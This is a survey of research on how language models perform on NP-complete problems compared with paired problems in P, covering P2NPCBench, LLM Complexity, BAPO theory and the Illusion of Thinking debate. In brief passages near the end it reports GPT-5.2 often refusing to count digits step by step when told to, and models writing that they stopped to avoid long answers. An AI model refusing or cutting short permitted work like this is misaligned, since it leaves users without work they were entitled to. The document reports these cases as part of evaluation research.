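In the scheduling pair, the version in P is the two-machine flow shop, where every job goes through the same two machines in the same order. Suppose three loads of laundry need a washer and then a dryer. Load A takes 1 hour to wash and 4 to dry, load B takes 3 and 2, and load C takes 2 and 3. Johnson's rule, published in 1954, starts with the loads that wash faster than they dry, shortest wash first, and then runs the rest, longest dry first. This gives the order A, C, B, which finishes in 10 hours. No order can finish sooner, because drying takes 9 hours in total and the dryer has to wait at least 1 hour for the first load to be washed. In the general job shop, each job has its own route through any number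 of machines, and nobody knows a fast rule that always finds the best schedule.

### Programs instead of answers

Unlike most of the benchmarks described so far, which give a model one instance to solve, P2NPCBench gives the model a description of the problem, and the model must write a Python program that solves any instance. A grader runs the program on small cases, large cases, and edge cases such as empty inputs. The model gets one attempt, and Sayeedi and colleagues count it as a success only if the program passes every test.

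This is closer to what a complexity class describes, because a class concerns algorithms for the whole problem. The tests can also be far larger than a model could work through in text. Some of the three-colouring tests have about 1,200 vertices.

### Disguising the problems

A model that recognises a textbook problem may recall its solution. To make recall harder, Sayeedi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the problem statements while four other models tried to solve them. After each round, an automated analysis looked for the clue that the successful models had relied on, and Gemini rewrote the statement to remove it. The process ended when all four models failed or after ten rounds.

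The rewriting follows eleven strategies. Some move the task to a new scenario or describe its structure without naming it, so that a scheduling problem becomes "Culinary Event Sequencing". Others are deliberately misleading. One makes a hard problem seem to have a shortcut, and another makes an easy problem seem to need advanced techniques.

Each rewrite had to leave the correct answers and the complexity class unchanged. A reference program had to reproduce every example in the new statement, and a model outside the panel of four had to solve the rewritten problem and pass the basic tests. A scan rejected statements containing words such as "clique" and "bipartite". GPT-5.6 Luna then rated each statement for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness, and the faithfulness score had to be perfect.

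Three students with programming contest experience compared 480 of the rewritten statements with the originals. By majority vote, they judged 20 unfaithful (12 for NP-complete problems and 8 for problems in P), and the team removed these from the benchmark. Nobody reviewed the other 1,600 or so statements this way. If they contain errors at the same rate, about 70 unfaithful statements remain, too few to explain the main result.

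The finished benchmark has 2,114 statements, 1,003 NP-complete and 1,111 in P. They all derive from 24 original problems in twelve pairs, and successive rewrites of the same statement count separately, so the statements are not independent tests.

### What the models scored

The table gives the average scores of the twelve models that Sayeedi and colleagues tested.

| Setting | NP-complete version | Version in P | Score, NP-complete | Score, P |
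|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Three colours | Two colours | 40.0% | 74.7% |
| Satisfiability | Up to three terms per clause | Two terms per clause | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| Matching | Triples from three sets | Pairs from two sets | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Clique or independent set | Any graph | Overlapping intervals on a line | 51.3% | 84.3% |
| Steiner tree | Connect some of the nodes cheaply | Connect all of them cheaply | 32.8% | 68.3% |
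| Job shop | Each job has its own route | Same two machines, same order | 28.6% | 73.6% |
| Exact cover | Sets of three elements | Sets of two elements | 21.0% | 62.2% |
| Linear arrangement | Any graph | Trees | 20.1% | 45.5% |
| Network flow | Several goods, in whole units | One kind of goods | 33.7% | 54.3% |
| Edge colouring | Three edges at every node | Two-colourable graphs | 24.2% | 26.7% |
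| Multiway cut | Separate three or more nodes | Separate two nodes | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Scheduling with required order | Several machines | One machine | 36.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | | | 35.4% | 63.8% |

All twelve models did worse overall on the NP-complete problems than on the paired problems in P. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, scored 68.4% on the NP-complete problems and 94.4% on those in P. Qwen3.8-27B had the widest gap, scoring 21.2% and 75.5%. When the paired problems are compared separately for each model and setting, the NP-complete score is lower in 137 of 144 comparisons. Kimi K3, an additional model not used in the rewriting, scored 37% and 87%.

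Pairing matters because scores also vary widely within a class. Scores on the P problems range from 26.7% to 84.3%, a spread twice as large as the average gap between the classes. Models did much better on three-way matching, which is NP-complete, than on edge colouring of two-colourable graphs, which is in P. Without pairing, the measured difference between P and NP-complete problems could therefore be almost anything, depending on which problems were included.

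### Ten times as much time

Sayeedi and colleagues gave programs for problems in P two seconds per test. They scored each program for the NP-complete problems under limits of one, two, five and ten seconds. Raising the limit from one second to ten increased average accuracy only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and no model gained more than 5.1 percentage points.

Even the ten-second average is lower than the 35.4% in the main results. Sayeedi and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is probably due to weighting. The main average gives all twelve settings equal weight, while the time-limit averages probably give every statement equal weight. For example, if models solve 20% of 100 statements in one setting and 50% of 50 statements in another, the average is 35% by setting but 30% by statement.

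They conclude from the small gain that most failures come from incorrect or broken programs and few from slow ones. The time limits alone cannot show this, because a correct program that needed a century would also fail under all four limits. If a program's running time doubles with each extra vertex, ten times as much time allows only about three more vertices. The way the programs failed is better evidence.

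### How the programs failed

Across about 1.35 million test runs, programs failed 60.9% of the tests for NP-complete problems and 37.6% of those for problems in P. Sayeedi and colleagues divide the failures into crashes, wrong answers and timeouts. Multiplying their shares by the failure rates gives the last two columns here:

| Type of failure | Share of failures, NP-complete | Share of failures, P | Share of all tests, NP-complete | Share of all tests, P |
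|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 44.1% | 23.2% | 26.9% | 8.7% |
| Wrong answer | 33.2% | 46.6% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Timeout | 22.7% | 30.2% | 13.8% | 11.4% |

Crashes account for about 18 points of the 23-percentage-point gap between the classes. Wrong answers and timeouts were only slightly more common for NP-complete problems. The crash figure for NP-complete problems is an estimate, because the grader recorded crashes as wrong answers and the team reran 300 of those cases to separate them. Crashes also weigh more heavily here than in the main scores, because a program that cannot start fails all its tests, while one with a small mistake may fail only a few.

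Nearly half of the crashes on NP-complete problems were syntax or indentation errors, which occurred because the program was cut off at the token limit or the model mixed explanations into the code. Another 27% came from misreading the input format. In one edge colouring attempt, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash wrote an outline in which every step was a placeholder comment, and the program crashed at the first undefined name.

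Some crashes come from exponential growth. For linear arrangement, the task of placing vertices in a row to minimize total edge length, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a correct program that stores a number for every subset of the vertices. With 50 vertices, it needed more than 10¹⁵ numbers and ran out of memory. But errors caused by instance size made up only about 12% of the crashes. Even with timeouts included, such errors account for less than a third of the failures on NP-complete problems.

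Complexity class may therefore matter mainly because it makes the program harder to write. A model can reproduce a short, well-known algorithm for many of the problems in P, but for an NP-complete problem it has to design a search that skips most of the possibilities, or find a method that works well enough on the tests. A longer program is more likely to contain mistakes or hit the token limit. The two scheduling settings fit this explanation, because their versions in P need little more than sorting and their gaps are the largest in the table. Edge colouring also fits, because its version in P needs a difficult algorithm and the gap between the two versions is almost zero. Exact cover fits less well, because its version in P requires a complicated matching algorithm, yet the models scored 41 points higher on it than on the NP-complete version. P2NPCBench does not record how long the solutions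 were, so its results cannot settle the question.

Allowing only one attempt probably made crashes more common. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote solvers for 100 combinatorial problems and received up to four rounds of feedback when a program crashed or ran too slowly. The most common failure was then returning no solution, nearly always because the program reached the 256-second limit. When models can repair their programs, timeouts may therefore account for a larger share of failures, as complexity theory would suggest.

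### How closely the twins match

Some pairs differ in more than one detail. The general job shop problem can have more machines than its paired version, as well as different routes. The input to the clique problem is a list of edges in one version and a list of intervals in the other.

The prompts also differ, because only those for NP-complete problems mention the four time limits and ask for "the single fastest correct algorithm you can". Wang and colleagues tested a similar request for efficiency. When models wrote plain Python, as they do in P2NPCBench, the request changed accuracy by less than four points. However, the share of returned solutions that were correct fell from 61% to 52% for the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The extra instruction may have lowered some scores in P2NPCBench, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points.

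The paired problems also differ in their grading and tests. For three colours, a program checks whether the submitted colouring is valid, whereas for two colours the output must match a reference answer exactly, so grading is if anything stricter on the problem in P. Some of the three-colouring tests are planted instances near the threshold where solutions disappear. Sayeedi and colleagues describe the solutions to these instances as "infeasible to find by search", but the models solved 40% of the three-colouring statements, and solving a statement required passing every test. Either clever programs can find these colourings, or some test sets don't include the hardest instances.

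The Steiner tree setting may have a more serious fault. According to the benchmark's description, a program must output the lowest cost of connecting the chosen nodes. But in the two failed attempts that Sayeedi and colleagues show, the input includes a cost limit and the expected answer is YES. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma-3-27B, working from different rewrites, both overlooked the limit and wrote programs that print a cost. Sayeedi and colleagues blame the models for misreading a limit that the story mentions only in passing, but the wording may be at fault, since both models made the same mistake. Still, most of the statements must have been clear enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.9% of them.

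The paired problems are otherwise similar. Statements average 391 words for NP-complete problems and 367 for problems in P, and the two classes have 434 and 415 test cases, respectively.

Sayeedi and colleagues also acknowledge several limitations. All the programs are in Python, and a faster language could change how many of them time out. Each model wrote only one program per statement. The rewriting may have targeted weaknesses of the four models on the panel, and some of the models in the results are closely related to those four.

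### Rewriting and the class gap

The team also compared scores on the original statements with those on the last rewrite of each. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems and from 86.0% to 56.4% on the problems in P, so the gap between the classes shrank from 24.6 to 14.5 percentage points. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original gap came from familiar textbook wording.

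That is plausible, but the problems in P were also rewritten more times. Rewriting stopped once all four panel models had failed, which took an average of 6.6 rounds for problems in P, the easier class, and 5.0 for the NP-complete ones. Some of the extra loss on problems in P may come from the extra rounds, and some from the strategy that makes easy problems look hard.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Models reportedly solved 55.0% of the original statements about matching in pairs, and fewer after rewriting, yet their average across all versions is 69.6%. The average gap across all versions is 28.4 points, wider than the gap either before or after rewriting. The exact size of the reduction is therefore uncertain.

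Accuracy changed sharply in some individual settings. Rewriting lowered accuracy on 2-SAT by 48.6 points but on 3-SAT by only 8.7, leaving 2-SAT with the lower score. Rewriting did not change either problem's complexity class, so a change of wording was enough to reverse their order.

### Hard problems as everyday stories

The rewriting in P2NPCBench was designed to make models fail, so it cannot show how much ordinary changes of wording matter. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) measured this in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* by presenting the same instances in different words. They used the NP-hard optimisation versions of graph colouring, knapsack and the travelling salesman problem.

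Each problem has a textbook version and three everyday versions. In one everyday version of graph colouring, the solver divides friends among as few birthday parties as possible without inviting former couples to the same party. Each of these four versions also has an inverted form. In inverted graph colouring, two nodes must have different colours if they are *not* connected. Duchnowski and colleagues replaced each graph with one that has only the edges the original lacks, so the same colourings are correct. The dataset contains 850 instances in eight versions each, for a total of 6,800 questions.

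The table shows how often two models found the best solution on randomly generated instances. The inverted questions here use textbook wording. In the middle column, GPT-4o wrote code that passed the instance to an optimisation solver instead of solving it itself.

| Problem | Wording | GPT-4o, in text | GPT-4o, with a solver | DeepSeek-R1, in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Textbook | 60.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% |
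| Graph colouring | Everyday | 55.3% | 12.2% | 97.1% |
| Graph colouring | Inverted | 0.7% | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Knapsack | Textbook | 50.0% | 89.3% | 62.7% |
| Knapsack | Everyday | 47.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| Knapsack | Inverted | 45.3% | 88.7% | 67.3% |
| Travelling salesman | Textbook | 37.3% | 86.0% | 34.7% |
| Travelling salesman | Everyday | 28.2% | 48.9% | 22.7% |
| Travelling salesman | Inverted | 28.0% | 75.3% | 28.0% |

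The everyday stories lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 to 9 points when it worked in text. Inverting the graph colouring problem lowered accuracy far more, by 62 points even for DeepSeek-R1. Duchnowski and colleagues take this as evidence that models often recite solutions from their training data. They checked whether GPT-4o had merely overlooked the inverted rule, but only about 10% of its wrong answers would have been correct for the textbook version. Telling models which textbook problem the question resembled usually did not close the gap.

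Inverted colouring may also involve more work. The textbook prompt lists the pairs of nodes that must have different colours, while in the inverted version the solver has to work out which pairs are missing from the list. Part of the drop may therefore come from this extra step rather than from memory, although a computer could produce the missing pairs almost instantly.

The choice of instances also mattered. In a second set, the team kept only instances that a simple greedy method fails to solve. GPT-4o solved 25% of the textbook graph colouring problems in this set, compared with 60% in the random one, while DeepSeek-R1 still solved 98%. When R1 failed on a question in text, it was usually because it ran out of tokens, as it did in 93 of the 100 failures the team examined.

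Stories do not always make a problem harder. *StoryCoder* (2026) reports that models wrote better code when programming problems were retold as coherent narratives. In *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), the accuracy of eight models varied widely between equivalent versions of a problem, and rewording helped in some cases and hurt in others. Relabelling the variables of a SAT formula had also changed models' verdicts without changing the logic. The same problem could therefore be much harder for models in one benchmark than in another, even if both assign it to the same complexity class.

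### Solving an instance or writing a program

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on what it had to produce. On the textbook travelling salesman problem, it rose from 37.3% to 86.0% when the model wrote code for a solver. The solver did the searching, and the model only had to translate the question, which takes work proportional to the length of the input. But the everyday wording lowered accuracy by 37 points with the solver and only 9 without it, so delegating the search made the result more dependent on how the model read the question.

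A model can also write the whole algorithm. Tang and colleagues found that writing code helped with GraphArena's larger graphs and harder tasks, although it lowered some scores on small graphs. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini design an algorithm before coding it. On large graphs, this raised its average from 36.6% to 99.9% on the polynomial tasks and from 3.3% to 91.8% on five of the NP-complete tasks, which narrowed the gap between the tiers from 33 points to 8.

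Hu and colleagues point out that exponential-time algorithms are often simple to design because they can just try every possibility. A reasonably efficient search finishes in time on GraphArena's small graphs, but the simple program is not enough for P2NPCBench, where some graphs have more than a thousand vertices.

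## Difficulty measured by how language models compute

If a model writes a program to solve a task, the computer that runs the program carries out the steps counted in complexity theory, but if the model answers in text, it has to carry out every step itself, one token at a time. Several research groups have therefore looked for measures of difficulty that fit how models compute.

### Token use and running time

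In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write more text on problems whose best known algorithms take longer in the worst case. They gave five open-weight models twelve tasks, mostly on lists of numbers, with inputs of 10 to 100 items and 32 instances of each size. The models had to reason in text without tools. The table shows how Wu and colleagues rated each task's running time and the average number of tokens the models used.

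| Task | What the model must find | Rated running time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sum | Four numbers with a given total | n³ | 1,968 |
| Four sum in range | Four numbers whose total is in a given range | n³ | 2,851 |
| Three sum in range | Three numbers whose total is in a given range | n² | 2,854 |
| Coin change | The fewest coins that make a given amount | Coin types × amount | 3,404 |
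| Subset sum | Any set of numbers with a given total | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Two sum closest | Two numbers whose total is closest to a target | n log n | 4,094 |
| Maximum subarray | The largest total of consecutive numbers | n | 4,411 |
| Sorting | The list in ascending order | n log n | 5,466 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | The longest rising series within a list | n log n | 7,907 |
| Longest common subsequence | The longest series of letters that two strings share | Product of the lengths | 10,505 |
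| Four sum closest | Four numbers whose total is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Knapsack | The most valuable items that fit | Items × capacity | 12,421 |

Wu and colleagues ranked the tasks by token use and by running time, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.008 to 0.213 across the five models. With only twelve tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these values are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

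The ratings also treat similar problems differently. Subset sum gets an exponential rating, while knapsack gets one based on its capacity, although both are NP-hard and both have algorithms that are fast when the numbers are small. Rating both as exponential would raise the correlation somewhat, because knapsack took the most tokens of any problem.

Four sum and four sum closest have the same rated running time in the table, but the model used more than five times as many tokens on the second. In four sum, the model can stop as soon as it finds four numbers with the right total. In four sum closest, the prompt states that no exact solution exists, so the model has to rule out every total that might be closer. This difference resembles the one between the search and optimisation versions of a problem.

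### Sorting against subset sum

*LLM Complexity* reports that on lists of 80 numbers, Nemotron-253B, one of the five models, needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum, even though subset sum is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the answer is long and must be exactly right, while a model can often solve subset sum by reasoning about a few numbers at a time.

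If a model put each of 80 numbers in the right place 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would sort the whole list correctly only 45% of the time.

The second half depends on the instances. Twenty whole numbers between 1 and 100 have 1,048,576 subsets but at most 2,001 different totals, because no subset can add up to more than 2,000. On average, more than 500 subsets share each total, and a target near the middle of the range typically has about 3,000 solutions. With 80 numbers, there are about 10²⁴ subsets and at most 8,001 totals. A solver can add numbers until it gets close to the target, then swap one or two to make up the difference. Subset sum becomes hard when the numbers have so many digits that few subsets share a total.

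Wu and colleagues do not state how large their numbers were or how they chose the targets, only that they used "task-specific generators". Their sample question asks for a subset of 96, 11, 82, 59 and 54 that adds up to 302, which is the total of the whole list. If the longer lists also contained two-digit numbers, most targets had an enormous number of solutions, and the comparison was between sorting and an easy kind of subset sum. That would still show that an NP-hard label is a poor guide to how much text a model needs, but it would not show that hard instances of subset sum are easier for a model than sorting.

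The instances may also explain why larger lists were not always harder. At a budget of 10,000 tokens, Nemotron-253B's accuracy on four sum closest did not fall steadily as the lists grew. A list of 100 numbers has 3.9 million sets of four. If the numbers were below 200, as in the sample question, those sets would have fewer than 800 possible totals, so a target that no set matches would usually have to be extremely high or low. If the target is above every possible total, the answer is the four largest numbers.

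### Accuracy at different token budgets

Wu and colleagues propose replacing running time with a score, also called LLM Complexity, that depends on how quickly accuracy rises as a model writes more. For each instance, they generated one reasoning text of up to 16,000 tokens, prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. They then cut the text at several lengths, from 1,000 tokens up, and asked the model for an answer at each cut.

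The score is 1 minus the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget, after scaling the area to lie between 0 and 1. Here are two invented tasks:

| Token budget | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on task A | 10% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on task B | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

On a logarithmic scale each doubling has the same width, so the area is the average height of four equal strips. For task A the strips have heights of 25%, 60%, 85% and 90%, which average 65%, so its LLM Complexity is 0.35. For task B they are 0%, 5%, 30% and 70%, and the score is 0.74. The model reaches the same final accuracy on both tasks but needs far more text to do so on task B. A task that the model never solves scores 1, no matter how far it is beyond the model's ability.

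Task rankings by LLM Complexity were largely consistent across models. When Wu and colleagues ranked all the combinations of task and size, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.761 to 0.919. LLM Complexity was no better on this test than the raw length of the models' reasoning, which gave an average of 0.836. It was more consistent than length when the wording of the prompts changed, with an average correlation between prompts of 0.913 compared with 0.875. On nine practical tasks about baggage fees, basketball transactions and taxes, the correlation between models' rankings was 0.941 by LLM Complexity and 0.697 by length.

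The score correlated much more strongly with the length of the correct answer (an average correlation of 0.60) than with the running time (0.28). On 200 mathematics problems, it barely correlated with difficulty labels that GPT-4o assigned using guidelines meant to reflect difficulty for people.

A drawback of LLM Complexity, as of NPPC's levels, is that someone must run models on a task before it has a score. The score therefore records difficulty without explaining it. The amount a model writes may also depend on how familiar the task is. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning could correlate with a maze's complexity when the maze resembled the training data, but the correlation disappeared for other kinds of maze.

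### Limits on answering at once

Theorists have studied which problems a language model can solve with a given amount of reasoning text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce one token, add that token to the input, and repeat. Each layer processes every position of the input at the same time, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

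A transformer that answers immediately resembles a circuit whose depth stays the same as its input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, where a majority gate is on if more than half its inputs are. The proofs assume that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

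TC⁰ is part of P. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that it covers sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers. Most theorists think it leaves out much of P, including the problem of deciding whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved TC⁰ and P to be different.

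Tracking shuffled cups is a simple task that probably lies outside TC⁰. Five cups stand in a row, and a text lists a series of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. The obvious method updates the order once per shuffle, so longer lists need more sequential steps, but a transformer's number of layers stays the same. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) tested transformers on combining such rearrangements. Without reasoning text, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of the five positions at random.

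Reasoning text removes the obstacle, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle and then has only one update to make at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much text is needed for what, and Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the results since then:

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or proportional to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
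| Proportional to n | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve |

The proof for polynomial text has two halves. The first shows that the transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. A computation of a million steps takes a million tokens. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote. The second half shows that the transformer cannot solve any problem outside P. A computer can produce each token in polynomial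 time, so it can also produce polynomially many tokens in polynomial time.

No transformer can therefore solve every instance of an NP-hard problem with a polynomial amount of reasoning text unless P equals NP, as Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning About Reasoning*. This makes the boundary between P and the NP-complete problems relevant to language models, but there is also a lower boundary within P. A model that answers without writing out any reasoning probably cannot solve every problem in P, and the easy tiers of benchmarks contain tasks on both sides of this lower boundary. In NPHardEval's P tier, for example, searching a sorted list is in TC⁰, while finding a shortest path probably is not.

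These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so, like complexity classes, they do not determine how hard a task is at a particular size. Even a small polynomial number of tokens can be impractical, since n² tokens for a 1,000-token input is a million. The theorems also show only that suitable transformer parameters exist, not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to trained models a central challenge for the field.

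### How much information must cross the input

A model that answers immediately can fail at a task well inside TC⁰. A single majority gate can decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, but models fail to do this for strings of a few hundred digits or fewer. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) propose that such failures occur because models cannot reliably pass much information from one part of their input to another.

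A bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, is an imaginary machine that expresses this idea. Its input is split in two at an arbitrary point. The machine has full access to the second part, but receives only two kinds of information about the first. One is a summary of at most *a* bits, computed from the first part alone, just as a transformer processes each token without access to later ones. The other is a set of at most *b* tokens from the first part. The machine can use the second part to choose these tokens, but must evaluate each one separately. It can do any amount of computation on what it receives.

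A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough to solve it for inputs of every length, wherever the cut falls. Otherwise it is BAPO-hard.

| Problem | Question | BAPO difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Which item is at a given position? | Easy |
| Equality | Are two strings the same? | Easy |
| Match2 | Does any number, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | Easy |
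| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | Hard |
| Match3 | Do any two numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | Hard |
| Reachability | Does a directed graph have a route from one node to another? | Hard |

For majority, the summary has to record how many ones the first part contains. If a string of 100 digits is cut in the middle, there are 51 possible counts, which take six bits to tell apart. For 1,000 digits, there are 501 possible counts, which take nine bits. The number of bits grows slowly, but no fixed number is enough for every length.

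Match2 is easy because the machine can compare each number with the last one and select any that fits. In Match3, whether a number is useful depends on a second number that may also be in the first part of the input, and the machine cannot process the two together. In reachability, the two nodes come at the end of the input, so the machine has to summarise the connections before it reads the nodes that determine which connections matter.

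All six problems are in P, and even Match3 takes only about n² steps. Benchmarks therefore put them all in a single easy tier, although some are BAPO-easy and others are BAPO-hard.

Schnabel and colleagues tested large and small GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 100 instances of each problem size, without letting them write out their reasoning. Most models did well on the easy problems at every size, though they did worst on Match2. On the hard problems, accuracy fell quickly as size increased, and at length 200 no model beat random guessing. The pattern was the same on practical versions of the tasks. The models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones (a form of index) than at deciding whether most reviews were positive (majority) or following a chain of variable assignments in a program (a form of reachability).

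These results fit the theory well, though the hard tasks sometimes differ from the easy ones in other ways. For example, in a list of 200 numbers, Match2 involves comparing the last number with 199 others, while Match3 involves 19,701 pairs. Majority is better evidence for a limit on information, because it takes very little computation by any method.

Difficulty by this measure also depends on how much reasoning text a model can write. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO with small, fixed limits can solve anything a computer can if it may write enough intermediate tokens. When they allowed ordinary models about 250 words of reasoning, accuracy improved modestly. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

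BAPO-hardness may mainly affect how many tokens a reasoning model uses to answer. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, for majority, Match3 and reachability, the number of reasoning tokens a BAPO with fixed limits needs grows at least in proportion to the input size. They also tested GPT-5.2 on 500 instances of each size, up to a size of 101. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy fell towards 50%. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use rose roughly in line with the input size. On easy problems such as equality, it was accurate without reasoning, and its token use did not rise as the inputs grew.

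As expected, shorter explanations helped GPT-5.2 less. With its internal reasoning off, it improved only somewhat on Match3 and reachability when it wrote 50 or 100 words, but it was nearly perfect with 200 words, even at size 101.

Majority was an exception. It can be solved with a short, simple procedure, but when Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count the ones step by step in its answer, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on strings of 101 digits and still got about a quarter of the longer strings wrong.

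### Long solutions that need no search

Solution length is another possible measure of difficulty. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that models fail more often on mathematics problems with longer reference solutions. This correlation does not show that length causes the failures, because deeper mathematics also tends to take longer to write out. Puzzles allow a cleaner test because the size of a puzzle determines the number of moves in its solution.

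*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. In another, pairs of an actor and an agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

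Accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size. The models also began to write less near that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, so they did not fail for lack of a method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had fundamental limits in exact computation.

However, a sharp collapse can happen without any special limit. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. But a constant error rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on twelve disks and only after more than 100 on ten. If every move had the same chance of error, the number of disks would not affect how soon the first mistake came.

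*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply, argued that the experiment had measured whether the models would write long lists. In one replication, posted by a Twitter user, models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. A hard limit on output cannot have caused the collapse, because the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The limit was 64,000 tokens, enough even for twelve disks, which take about 41,000. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable figures.

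Lawsen also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so a long solution requires care but no search. In Blocks World, another of the four puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The player has many options at each move, and finding the shortest solution is NP-hard.

The results for river crossing support this objection. Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but typically went wrong after about four in river crossing. It almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and caution against using computational complexity alone to decide which puzzle is harder for a model. They use it to track a model's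 performance within each puzzle.

As Lawsen pointed out, the river crossing instances with six or more pairs were impossible because the boat held only three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted them as failures. The impossible instances do not explain why the models failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they requested only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, which counts against Lawsen's view that length was the only obstacle. However, starting partway through may itself make the puzzle harder, because the model must work out the next move from the position of the disks.

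The river-crossing tests used only solvable instances. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has a simple method in which two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until all 100 pairs are across after 197 trips. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent. This method fails when the boat holds only three people, and the solver has to search for one of the few safe sequences. The hardest instances were therefore among the smallest, and their solutions were much shorter than the one for 100 pairs.

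### Predicting failure from the constraints

If the need for search matters more than size or length, how a question's constraints fit together should help predict whether a model answers it correctly. In *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven benchmarks, including satisfiability puzzles, Hamiltonian paths and school mathematics.

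In the CIRCE method, a language model first lists the question's variables, constraints and goal, without solving it. A conventional program then turns the list into a graph that links each constraint to the variables it mentions. For Hamiltonian path questions, 92.5% of these graphs were correct, compared with 68% when the language model drew the graph itself.

A small predictor then estimates the chance that a particular model will answer correctly. One version uses 41 measurements of the graph, such as its size and the number of links per node. Another uses a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes and so preserves more of the graph's layout.

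Hong and colleagues judged the predictions by how well they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neural network's predictions averaged 0.730 across the seven benchmarks and four models, including GPT-6 Luna, and those based on the 41 measurements averaged 0.703. The best of the other methods, which uses ratings of the abilities a question demands, averaged slightly less, at 0.691.

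The neural network averaged 0.79 on Hamiltonian path questions alone. These questions all come from one NP-complete problem, so a complexity class would give them the same rating and score 0.5. But a method based only on the wording of the questions scored 0.76, so most of the network's predictive power does not depend on drawing the graph.

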